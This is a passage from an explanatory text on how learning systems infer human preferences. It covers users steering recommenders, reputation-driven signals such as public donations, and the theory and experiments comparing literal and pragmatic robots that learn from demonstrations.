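- Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't explain which behavior the algorithm would use. It would have been hard to guess that the researchers were looking for more skips or clicks.
- People who had heard that listening time counted used the like and dislike buttons less than the group without new information, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons.
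- The prospect of recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, but older people only 1.3 more. A wish to please the researchers wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

The drop in likes is less convincing because participants eager to please could have concluded that the buttons now mattered less. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain this way.

Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence for one prediction of the theory, that information about the algorithm matters most to people who expect recommendations from it. People who expected no recommendations also adjusted their likes. They may have brought habits from real music services or wanted to tell the researchers what they liked. Their likes were still signals, because they changed with what the algorithm was said to track, but they may not have been attempts to get better recommendations.

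Self-interest probably played a part. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music recommenders more than once a week, but only 1.5 among people who used them less often. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, though they also have more practice with the buttons.

### Steering on real platforms

After the experiment, participants wrote about whether they "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify these answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 percent as clearly strategic, 28 percent as not strategic and 25 percent as unclear. These figures are rough, because the strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

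The answers describe both helping the recommender and hiding from it. One person leaves a playlist from a single genre running for a day or two, to stand out as a fan of that genre and get more music like it. Another wants their behavior to reveal as little as possible, so that YouTube can't pigeonhole them. They click "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, and even leave the room while something is playing.

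In an earlier survey of 100 American TikTok users, nearly 60 percent also said they did things to curate their feed (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023, *Recommending to Strategic Users*). For example, 21 percent made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17 percent used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. About 30 percent said they would behave differently in a private mode that recorded nothing. Some would watch videos they enjoy but don't want their feed filled with.

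Haupt and colleagues also asked people which of several unrelated videos they would watch to get more sports or less make-up. To get more sports, many chose a video about cutting beards. More than half of the respondents explained their choices by what is traditionally associated with men or women. Such a signal works only if the algorithm has learned the same associations.

Both surveys recruited people from sites that pay for online tasks, so the percentages may not apply to users in general. Interviews give a better idea of what the behavior means to people. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Designers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping. Li and colleagues divide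 implicit feedback into intentional and unintentional, the same distinction as between signals and cues. Their interviewees skipped and clicked intentionally especially to make their feeds more varied or more relevant, while their unintentional feedback came mostly from watching.

People may also ignore a recommendation for reasons other than informing the platform. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from shifting too far. If that is their only reason, the missing click is neither a deliberate signal to the platform nor evidence of boredom.

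### Is this strategy or just planning?

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) say that strategic behavior by users is "likely to be relatively limited". They expect most users to pick whichever option they like best, perhaps with some random noise, and expect much more strategic behavior from content creators.

Part of this disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues discuss someone who picks a song they don't like in order to get better songs by the same artist, much as the Blink-182 listener did. They call this planning, as long as the user thinks the recommender follows a fixed policy or is trying to help. They would call it strategic if the user believed the recommender was pushing certain content regardless of the user's interests and acted to prevent that. Both cases are strategic under Cen and colleagues' definition.

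The music experiment is good evidence against the idea that users just pick what they like. It doesn't contradict Boutilier and colleagues' narrower claim that users rarely think through the equilibrium of the whole system. Participants responded to a simple description of an algorithm and didn't have to consider how a platform might change its algorithm once it noticed their behavior.

The broader definition is more useful for a reward learner, which has to account for a "like" on a song the user hates whether or not we call the press strategic. The narrower claim matters for choosing a model of the user. The model should allow for people who follow simple theories of how the learner works, but it shouldn't assume that they have solved a signaling game.

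### Exaggerating to a recommender that wants to help

People may have reason to distort their behavior even when the recommender's goal is exactly the same as theirs. Haupt and colleagues show this with a noisy signaling game, which is essentially an assistance game with many users. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. New users then go through a trial period, the cold start, in which the platform shows them a mixture of content and records what they watch. It then recommends one type of content to each user. The records are noisy because they depend partly on chance, such as which videos came up.

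Watching a video is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and skipping is worth 0. If only the trial period mattered, users would watch exactly what they liked. A naive platform is a literal learner because it assumes they do. An anticipating platform knows how common each taste is and chooses its recommendation rule with users' responses in mind. Haupt and colleagues argue that when a naive platform serves at least two types of content and users care enough about the future, some users will generally distort what they watch.

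In a simplified example, 40 of 100 new users want opera videos and 60 want football. During the trial, the platform shows everyone a cat video, which they all like. Each user also has a 50% chance of seeing an opera video and an independent 50% chance of seeing a football video. The platform records only what people watch. It then recommends either opera or football, which is worth 10 to a user if it matches their favorite and 0 otherwise.

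If people watch what they like, 20 opera fans and 30 football fans, half of each group, end up with a record that contains only the cat video. The platform recommends football to all 50 because most of them are football fans. As a result, half of the opera fans get the wrong recommendations, and all of the football fans get the right ones.

Now suppose the opera fans skip the cat video. An empty record then identifies an opera fan, and a record with only the cat video identifies a football fan. Each opera fan gives up 1 during the trial but avoids an even chance of losing 10. The football fans have no reason to change what they watch, so this is a separating equilibrium. However, the naive platform now wrongly infers that opera fans dislike cat videos.

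The loss falls on the minority because the platform was already resolving unclear records in the majority's favor. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) proves a more general version of this point. If errors affect both groups symmetrically, even a recommender that maximizes users' welfare will recommend the minority's content at a rate no higher than the minority's share of the population. In the example, the platform recommended opera to 20 percent of users when 40 percent wanted it. With asymmetric errors, the rate for the minority's content can be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's share.

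Opera fans could also exaggerate by watching opera videos they dislike. While the platform still recommends football to people with unclear records, a fan who sits through one bad opera video loses 1 and secures recommendations worth 10. A naive platform would then conclude that opera fans like every opera video. One TikTok user in the survey described doing this, watching videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested. In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority users both avoid mainstream content and watch too much of their own, although under the example's recommendation rule, avoiding mainstream content would be enough.

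Exaggeration can also hurt other members of the same group. Suppose there are equally many opera and football fans, and the number of cat videos they watch follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of four for opera fans and eight for football fans. With no other evidence, the platform's best guess is that anyone who watches five or fewer is an opera fan. If opera fans cut back to an average of two, the cutoff falls to four, so an opera fan who watches five now gets football. Haupt and colleagues conclude that when there are two types of users, each user would do at least as well if the others of their type stopped distorting their behavior. That isn't true in my example of a hundred users, where the opera fans do better if they all skip the cat video than if none do.

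Haupt and colleagues propose three interventions for a platform that can't anticipate everything its users do. The table shows the result of applying each one to the 100 users before any of them adapt to the new rule.

| | Opera fan's payoff | Football fan's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches what they like | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Opera fans skip the cat video | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Platform counts each opera fan twice | 11.5 | 6.5 |
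| Platform promises to ignore cat videos | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Platform shows everyone an opera video | 12 | 11.5 |

Counting minority users more heavily makes the platform resolve unclear records in their favor. Opera fans can then watch the cat video and still get opera, but football fans with unclear records get opera too, so they now have a reason to skip the video.

A platform's promise not to learn from how people respond to mainstream content works like an automatic incognito mode. Opera fans no longer gain anything by skipping the cat video, but the platform loses the information it got from those skips. Haupt and colleagues note the same trade-off in their example. The promise makes more sense when the platform has plenty of other evidence about people's tastes.

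Changing what people see during the trial works best here, because one opera video separates the two groups without anyone having to pretend. In practice, the most informative videos may not be the ones new users enjoy most, and a platform with thousands of niche interests can't show everyone a video about each.

### How steering misleads a platform

Users who steer a recommender can help the platform in the short term but mislead it about the future. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates this with a film service that recognizes only three types of viewer: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like both.

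Say the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a viewer enjoys eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service infers that they like both genres and recommends equal amounts of each, so they enjoy half of what it recommends. If they ignore the two comedies, it recommends almost nothing but horror, and they enjoy about 80 percent, which also benefits a service that earns money from clicks.

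Now the service considers showing less toxic content, which would mean recommending fewer horror films. In its data, this viewer never clicks on comedies, so the service expects to lose clicks. But the viewer ignored comedies only because of how the old algorithm worked, and might start clicking on them under the new one. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry construct a case in which the platform predicts that a helpful change will hurt it. They also prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is very similar to the old one and the platform's models of users are flexible enough to describe almost any behavior.

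Adding more detailed user models can also backfire. Suppose the service adds a fourth user type that matches the viewer's selective clicking better than "likes horror" does, but leads to recommendations the viewer doesn't want. Ignoring comedies no longer gets them a good feed, so they switch to other behavior, and the service may get fewer clicks.

A platform might try to avoid this by relying on behavior that people don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect that to work only until users find out. The music experiment weakly supports their prediction. People varied their listening time more from song to song if they had heard that it counted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

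### Steering together

Many recommenders predict what one person will like from what similar people liked, so users can also influence one another's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Some do this in organized campaigns to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

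Fedorova and colleagues study when such a campaign can work. In their model, the recommender compresses a large table of ratings into a few patterns and drops the weak ones, because it can't fully explore everyone's tastes. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value. If n people each give the same book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, that pattern has strength √n.

For example, suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 1, and four other readers rate a niche book 1. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 2. If the recommender ignores patterns with a strength of 2.5 or less, it learns nothing about the niche book and recommends the popular one to everybody. But if 12 of the 100 readers also rate the niche book 0.5, despite having no interest in it, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 2.57 and the recommender keeps it. It then recommends the niche book to the four readers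 who want it and still recommends the popular one to everyone else.

The campaign has to be strong enough to get the niche book noticed, but not so strong that the recommender misjudges the participants. If the 12 readers rated the niche book above 1, the recommender would start recommending it to them. The readers also need to know roughly where the recommender's cutoff is, which real users usually don't.

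These readers misreport their tastes, yet the recommendations become more accurate. The campaign, which users may see as a protest, therefore benefits a platform that optimizes for accuracy. It also benefits a platform that optimizes only for engagement, because it adds interactions.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then altered the records of 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular titles to make them appear to support ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The result is evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that an ordinary campaign would succeed, because few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers.

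Fans can use similar methods just to promote a song they like. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a study with Celestine Mendler-Dünner in which a group of listeners add a song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions. In tests on a recommender model released by a major streaming platform, this made the model recommend the song more often and left recommendations of other songs largely unchanged. The recommender learns from playlists which songs go together, and these listeners choose the song's neighbors to influence what other people are recommended.

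## Signals meant for other people that the learner also sees

A dinner host may play four hours of jazz because the guests will think it sophisticated. The music service logs all of it, though the host isn't trying to teach the service anything or steer its recommendations, and may have forgotten that it keeps a record.

The host chose jazz for what the guests would infer from it, so the choice is a signal, and the recommendation service also receives the data. Unlike a teacher or a strategic listener, the host would respond only to a change in the guests' conclusions, not the learner's. In the honesty condition, the gain from passing for a jazz lover is therefore the guests' admiration, which the service can't change by making recommendations differently.

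Much of the behavior a learner could observe, including social media posts, product reviews and donations with a name attached, is meant as a signal to other people.

### Three motives for one donation

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model people who do good partly in order to look good. Someone who contributes an amount a to a cause gets

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[μ·E(v | a, y) − ν·E(m | a, y)].

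The first part is the direct benefit, where v is how much the person cares about the cause, m is how much they care about money, and y is any payment per unit contributed. C(a) is the cost of contributing. The last part is reputation, where E(v | a, y) is what observers conclude about the person's concern for the cause and E(m | a, y) is what they conclude about the person's greed. The weights μ and ν measure how much the person cares about these conclusions, and x measures how visible the contribution is.

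People contribute until the marginal cost equals the sum of the three motives, so a contribution reveals only that sum. Payment makes the contribution harder to interpret. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson in which 52 percent of women agreed to become blood donors without payment, 30 percent agreed for about $7, and 53 percent agreed when they could pass the $7 on to a charity. Payment may have put some women off because it made giving blood look less generous. Among men, the corresponding figures were 28, 37 and 33 percent.

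Reputation causes the same trouble when nobody gets paid. Suppose residents donate to a park fund, in units of $10, and a donation of a costs the donor a²/2. Their concern for the park, v, averages 4 with a variance of 1. Their concern for reputation, μ, also averages 4 but has a variance of 4, and is unrelated to v. In equilibrium each person gives

a = v + x·ξ·μ,

where ξ is how much an observer's estimate of v rises when a donation is one unit larger. Observers discount large donations because some people give for show, and ξ solves

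ξ = 1 / (1 + 4x²ξ²).

Ann cares a lot about the park (v = 5) and little about her reputation (μ = 2). Tom cares less about the park (v = 3) and more about his reputation (μ = 6). The table shows what each of them gives and the best estimate of v that anyone could make from each donation.

| Visibility x | ξ | Ann gives | Tom gives | Average donation | Estimate of Ann's v | Estimate of Tom's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
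| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

At x = 1, Tom and Ann both give $60, and no inference method can distinguish them from that donation alone. A literal learner, which ignores reputation, would conclude that v is 6 for both. At x = 5, Tom gives more than Ann, so the learner would wrongly rank his v above hers.

Publicity also has diminishing returns. Raising visibility, x, from 1 to 5 only doubles the extra giving, because people increasingly suspect donors of showing off. Bénabou and Tirole find that at high visibility, the effect on contributions grows roughly with the cube root of x.

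### More giving, less information

In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) ask how visible a benevolent authority should make people's behavior. Publicity requires almost no resources and makes people more generous. But the authority also wants to learn from people's behavior so that it can make a decision of its own.

The game starts when the authority, called the principal, chooses x. People then decide how much to contribute, knowing how much they care about others and about their reputation, and something about how valuable the cause is. The principal sees the average contribution, gets some independent information about the cause, and then decides how much to contribute itself.

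In the park example, the principal is a town council. If all the residents know how useful the park is, then

average donation = V + x·ξ·M,

where V is how much residents care about the park on average and M is their average concern for reputation. The council knows neither. Differences between individuals, such as Ann and Tom, cancel out in the average, but uncertainty about M doesn't. Suppose V and M are each expected to be 4, with a variance of 1. At x = 5, the council expects an average donation of 8. If it turns out to be 9, residents may value the park more than the council thought, or this may just be a year in which people care more about appearances. The council should attribute a share

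1 / (1 + x²ξ²)

of the surprise to the park, which is half at x = 5, 80 percent at x = 1 and all of it when donations are private.

A bigger town wouldn't help, because even if the council observed a million donations and knew the average to the cent, it still couldn't split that average into V and M.

Ali and Bénabou separate three effects of publicity that bear on the principal's choice. Publicity increases contributions, which is good as long as people would otherwise give too little. It makes contributions vary for reasons unrelated to the value of the cause, which is wasteful. It also makes the average contribution less informative, so the principal makes a worse decision afterward.

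The next table applies their formula to the park. It assumes that an average donation of 8 would be best for society and that the council gives residents' costs the same weight as its own. It leaves out the pleasure people take in giving or being admired. The council's marginal cost rises a tenth as fast as a resident's, so the council has a large decision to get right.

| What the council knows about M | Best visibility x | Average donation expected |
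|---|---|---|
| Knows it from the start | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Learns it before making its own contribution | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Never learns it | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Never learns it, and V has a variance of 4 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Even a council that knows M stops well short of x = 5, because publicity makes people like Tom give more than the cost to them justifies. The largest drop comes when the council can no longer tell generosity from concern for appearances.

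In the last row, residents' values are less predictable, so the council has more to learn from their behavior and gives them more privacy. In *Image Versus Information*, the working-paper version, Ali and Bénabou (2016) conclude that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. If fear of stigma keeps everyone's behavior the same while their opinions shift, lawmakers will learn of the shift too late. The working paper also gives the example of a firm that publicizes each salesperson's results. The firm will sell more, but it may not learn that customers don't like the product.

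The 2020 paper proves this general result for changes in V when people's values really differ, or when they know much more about the cause than the principal does. But unpredictability in M can have the opposite effect over an intermediate range, because once donations are hard to interpret, extra publicity destroys little additional information and the principal can use it to raise more money.

### What changes when people are watched

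*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers and found that people behave slightly more generously on average when others can observe them. The average correlation was 0.14, which for two groups of equal size is a difference of a little under 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger in laboratories than in the field or online, and larger when people expected their choices to affect how others would treat them.

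This shows a learner how far behavior moves, but not how much less informative it becomes. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, a learner could subtract the exaggeration, as the household robot did with its flatmates' claims. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) makes the same point with a signaling model in which information must be lost only if people differ enough in how much they care about their reputation.

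Braghieri measured how much people change their answers when others might see them. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated their agreement with statements on sensitive topics, such as reparations for slavery and trigger warnings in classrooms. Braghieri promised some of them anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered socially acceptable. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the gap between them and liberals was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

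Braghieri measured information by how much the answers revealed about students' demographics and about choices they made with money at stake. Public answers revealed 25 to 50 percent less than private ones. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* gives 30 to 50 percent for the version published in 2024. The loss of information was substantial even though the average answer shifted only modestly.

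Public statements can still be good evidence. For *Virtue Signals* (2025), Angeli and Lowe emailed 11,450 American academics who used Twitter, posing as students who wanted to meet about graduate study. Each student was randomly given a distinctively Black or White name. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a White one. Those who had were 1.9 points more likely to accept a meeting with a Black student, though that gap could be due to chance. In a separate study of 1,704 non-academics, those who agreed to retweet a civil rights organization gave it 53 percent more money in private.

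The tweets were less informative when more people were paying attention. Tweets from right after the murder of George Floyd, when academics were under pressure to speak out, did not help predict how an academic would treat Black students once Angeli and Lowe accounted for later tweets. Original tweets likewise did not improve predictions based on retweets, which bring the person less credit. Neither comparison is randomized, and people who tweet at different times or in different ways may differ in other respects. In the donation study, the retweet predicted donations 23 percent less well than a private statement of support, but this difference could be due to chance.

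In theory, concern for reputation can make advice completely uninformative, even when the adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes how this happens when the adviser is afraid enough of seeming biased.

### Interpreting an overheard signal

A reward learner that sees only Ann's public donation has one equation with two unknowns. If it also sees her give $50 anonymously, it has a second equation and can work out that v is 5 and that reputation accounts for the other $10. A learner should therefore look for the same person making similar choices in front of different audiences.

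It can include the audience in the noisily rational model by writing

P(a | θ, μ, audience) ∝ exp(β · [Q(a, θ) + x·μ·R(a)]),

where R(a) is how well the person expects the audience to think of them after action a. The learner then estimates θ and μ together. R(a) depends on who is watching, since a donation that impresses colleagues might embarrass someone in front of their family. It also depends on what the person believes the audience will conclude, which may be wrong. When Braghieri paid other students to predict the results of the experiment, they were fairly good at predicting the average shift, but most failed to see that political ideology was the main difference between those who shifted a lot and those who didn't. About half of the graduate students whom Angeli and Lowe surveyed thought academics' tweets about racial justice were close to uninformative, which was too cynical.

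The robot's flatmates adjusted their claims to how it used them. An overhearing learner can avoid this problem because the signals are meant for someone else. The dinner host will play the same jazz however the music service interprets it, so the service can improve its model without making its data worse. This stops being true once people realize that the service is listening and care what it does, as with the users who hide their tastes from a recommender.

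People don't necessarily stop caring about their image when they act in private. Someone who suspects that an "anonymous" choice might leak still has an audience. Bénabou and Tirole also point out that their model works equally well if the observer is the person's own later self, who remembers what they did better than why. They cite an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which many apparently generous people acted selfishly once they could avoid finding out how their choice affected others.

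All of this advice for reward learners is inferred from studies of people judging people. None of these experiments trained a reward learner on public and private behavior and compared what it inferred from each, and no study has tested whether modeling the audience would correct the difference. A system trained mostly on public posts would probably overestimate how much people care about whatever their audiences admire. The error could be much larger or smaller than Braghieri's figures, which come from students answering questions about a few contentious topics.

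### Is a good reputation worth learning about?

One might object that Tom's wish to look generous is as much his own as his wish for a better park. If he is willing to spend $30 on his reputation, a system meant to learn what he wants should not filter out that wish.

The objection is right that the learner shouldn't discard μ, which is why the learner should estimate it separately. Suppose Tom asks an assistant to handle his donations. If it has concluded that he cares about the park at a level of 6, it may give $60 anonymously, which is twice what he would choose to give in private and does nothing for his reputation. An assistant with separate estimates of μ and of how much Tom cares about the park would give $30 when nobody will know and $60 when his name will be on the list.

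Deciding how much weight reputation deserves is harder for a learner that serves many people. Ali and Bénabou leave the question open by including a separate weight for the satisfaction people get from their image. When everyone cares equally about reputation, the gains and losses cancel out, because observers who reason correctly can't think everyone is better than average. Helping every resident look more generous than the others would then cost the residents money without improving their average reputation, though the park would benefit.

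A stronger version of the objection is that a person's public behavior may be closer to what they value than their private behavior. Someone who eats meat alone but orders vegetarian food with friends may be showing off, or may be relying on their friends to help them live up to a standard they sincerely hold. In the model, the private motive is labeled "intrinsic", but that label doesn't show that the person would endorse it on reflection. A learner can compare the two settings to learn how much the audience matters to this person, but it would probably have to ask them, preferably in private, which diet they want an assistant to shop for.

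## What goes wrong when the learner misjudges whether it is being taught

The music service that logged the jazz at a dinner party recorded a signal meant for the guests. When the learner itself might be the audience, it also has to judge whether the person was addressing it, and it can assume so wrongly or fail to recognize it.

A learner that mistakes a literal person for a teacher infers too much from what the person didn't do. Suppose a homeowner who doesn't mind people crossing the lawn happens to take the pavement. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

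A learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior infers too little. If a homeowner walks on the pavement to show that the grass is off limits, a robot that makes this mistake still estimates a one-in-three chance that walking on the grass is allowed.

### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan proved that in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. Call the literal person H0, the teaching person H1, the literal robot R0 and the pragmatic robot R1. (These labels differ from those of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, whose R1 was the literal robot.) If U is the average payoff that a pair earns, then

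U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof takes one step per inequality:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) because R1 is a best response to H1, so no other robot earns more with a teaching person. This assumes that the pragmatic robot has exactly the right model of how people teach.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) because a teaching person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. The person needn't teach optimally, or even well, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse.
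3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1) because R0 is a best response to H0. This assumes that the literal robot has the right model of literal people, including how often they make mistakes, and the right prior over their goals.

The steps join into a chain only because both players have the same payoff. If a homeowner privately gained from damage to the lawn, the second step would show that "teaching" raises the homeowner's payoff, but the same teaching could lower the robot's. The ranking therefore doesn't apply to raters or users who want to mislead the learner.

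The same proof works for any level of mutual reasoning and the one above it, because it doesn't depend on H0 being the simplest possible person. A robot that overestimates people's reasoning by one level therefore never does better than one that underestimates it by one level.

An example with made-up payoffs illustrates the ranking. Suppose the delivery robot can treat the lawn as permitted, treat it as forbidden, or ring the bell and ask. A right conclusion is worth 1 to the team and a wrong one −2. Asking is worth 0.5, because it gives the right answer but disturbs the homeowner. Half of all homeowners permit walking on the grass, and those who do have no preference between the two routes to the gate. After seeing a homeowner walk along the pavement, the literal robot is unsure enough to ask, while the pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden.

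| Homeowner | Robot | Payoff if permitted | Payoff if forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Depending on the homeowner, the literal robot averages 0.625 or 0.75, and the pragmatic robot averages 0.25 or 1. The literal robot is safer in that its worst average is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, and by the ranking this holds in every common-payoff game.

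A designer who has some idea of how many people teach may still do better with the pragmatic robot. With these payoffs, it earns more overall if more than 60 percent of homeowners are teaching. If asking were worth only 0.2, that threshold would fall to about 27 percent. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to find the threshold.

The third step can also fail in practice. In the simulated four-recipe kitchen of Malik and colleagues, perfectly rational solo experts got the right meal slightly more often with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one. Unless this was chance, the literal robot wasn't quite a best response to those experts.

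### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations from the colored-tile grid. Some people had played only for points, while others had also been showing a partner which colors were safe. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot each inferred from the demonstrations which of the eight reward functions was the true one. Both robots used Ho and colleagues' models of people, with the settings that had best matched the demonstrations.

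As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theory predicts the opposite. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate. So the first step of the proof failed because real teachers didn't behave as the pragmatic robot's model predicted.

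One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the people who were supposed to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of those who were only playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed.

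They also tried a model in which a person can switch between teaching and acting literally at every step, following the teaching model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the teaching group as a whole, and the pragmatic robot was 97 percent accurate with simulated people who all had that value. Accuracy fell to 90 percent again when each simulated person instead had the α that best fitted a particular participant, because the robot then faced a mixture of people who taught often and people who hardly taught at all.

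Even a slight mixture of the two models, with α at 0.01 or 0.99, fitted people far better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some steps that people do take. If a step has a probability of one in a million under the teaching model and 0.3 under the literal one, mixing in 1 percent of the literal model makes the step about 3,000 times as likely.

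None of this fully explains the result. Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one in the simulations. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the literal robot's performance less.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is this particular model of teaching, not the idea of reading a demonstration as a lesson. Ho and colleagues showed the same demonstrations to human observers, who were slightly more accurate when told that the demonstrator was teaching. There was no sign that this helped less when the demonstrator had in fact only been playing (p = 0.52 for the difference). The comparison with the robots is loose, since the observers judged one color at a time and the robots had to get all three right. Still, people seem to interpret lessons in a way that works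 even when the demonstrator is teaching half-heartedly or not at all.

### Predicting behavior and inferring goals

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't improve its guesses about their goals. They used the model that mixes teaching and literal steps, which predicted what people in the teaching group did much better than the pure teaching model did.

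They give a small numerical example of how a model can predict behavior better and still be worse at inferring goals. The version here adds a kitchen setting. A robot has a record of which drink each of nine people wanted and what each picked up first. Three wanted tea and six wanted coffee.

| | Teapot | Kettle | Coffee press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

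In both model A and model B, tea drinkers pick up the teapot with probability 2/3 and the kettle with probability 1/3. In model A, coffee drinkers pick up the kettle with probability 1/3 and the press with probability 2/3, as in the record. Model B wrongly swaps these two probabilities for coffee drinkers.

A model's score for predicting behavior is the product of the probabilities it assigns to what each person did, given what that person wanted. Model A scores (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ and model B scores (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵, so A's score is four times B's.

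To measure how well it infers goals, multiply the probabilities it gives to what each person wanted, given what they did. The robot starts at even odds between tea and coffee. The teapot and the press give the goal away under both models, so only the three people who picked up the kettle matter. Model A puts tea and coffee at 1/2 each after seeing the kettle, and scores (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model B puts coffee at 2/3, and scores

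(1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/27,

which is about 0.148 and beats A's 0.125. (The paper misprints this value as (1/3) · (2/3)³, which would be less than 1/8.)

Bayes' rule explains how the two scores can come apart. For any model,

P(behavior | goal) = P(goal | behavior) · P(behavior) / P(goal).

A model can therefore predict well because it captures how common each behavior is overall, even if it is poor at telling goals apart. Conversely, a model that wrongly assigned a probability near 1 to picking up a spoon first, but had the right proportions for everything else, would predict behavior badly and still infer goals perfectly.

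In the kitchen, though, model B wins partly by luck. The robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, but twice as many people in the record wanted coffee as tea, and B's error about coffee drinkers happens to cancel the error in the robot's prior. With the correct prior, A scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and B scores 16/125 (0.128). Before giving up on an accurate model of behavior, a designer should check whether the robot's prior matches how common each goal is.

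A designer could also fit the model directly for accuracy in inferring goals. Milli and Dragan mention this option but warn that it is harder, because each demonstration's score involves a sum over every possible goal. This approach also requires demonstrations by people whose goals the designer already knows.

### Is a pragmatic robot easier to steer?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to this criticism in 2026. They argue that "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome.

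Their own block game is a good place to compare this argument with the ranking. Suppose again that the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20 percent. If all the players choose their best moves and a literal person picks at random between equally good ones, the pairs earn the following points from the last two blocks:

| Person | Robot | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape | Average |
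|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and a literal person does better with the literal robot. But someone who wants the wide shape gets 0 from the literal robot whichever move they make. With the pragmatic robot, one move leads to the wide shape and another to the tall one, so a person who knows this can always get what they want. A literal person who wants the tall shape earns only 1 on average because half the time they unknowingly make the move that leads to the wide shape.

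The ranking compares what people get if they keep their habits, while the reply concerns what they could get if they knew how the robot would respond. A pragmatic robot can be easier to steer and still do worse with people who aren't trying to steer it, because it also responds strongly to moves they didn't mean as signals.

They also rely on different assumptions. The ranking assumes that each robot is right about the kind of person it expects and how common each goal is. Suppose the robots in the block game still start with a 20 percent chance that the person wants the wide shape, but half of the people want it. With literal people, the literal robot then averages 1 point and the pragmatic one 1.5, so the last step of the ranking fails.

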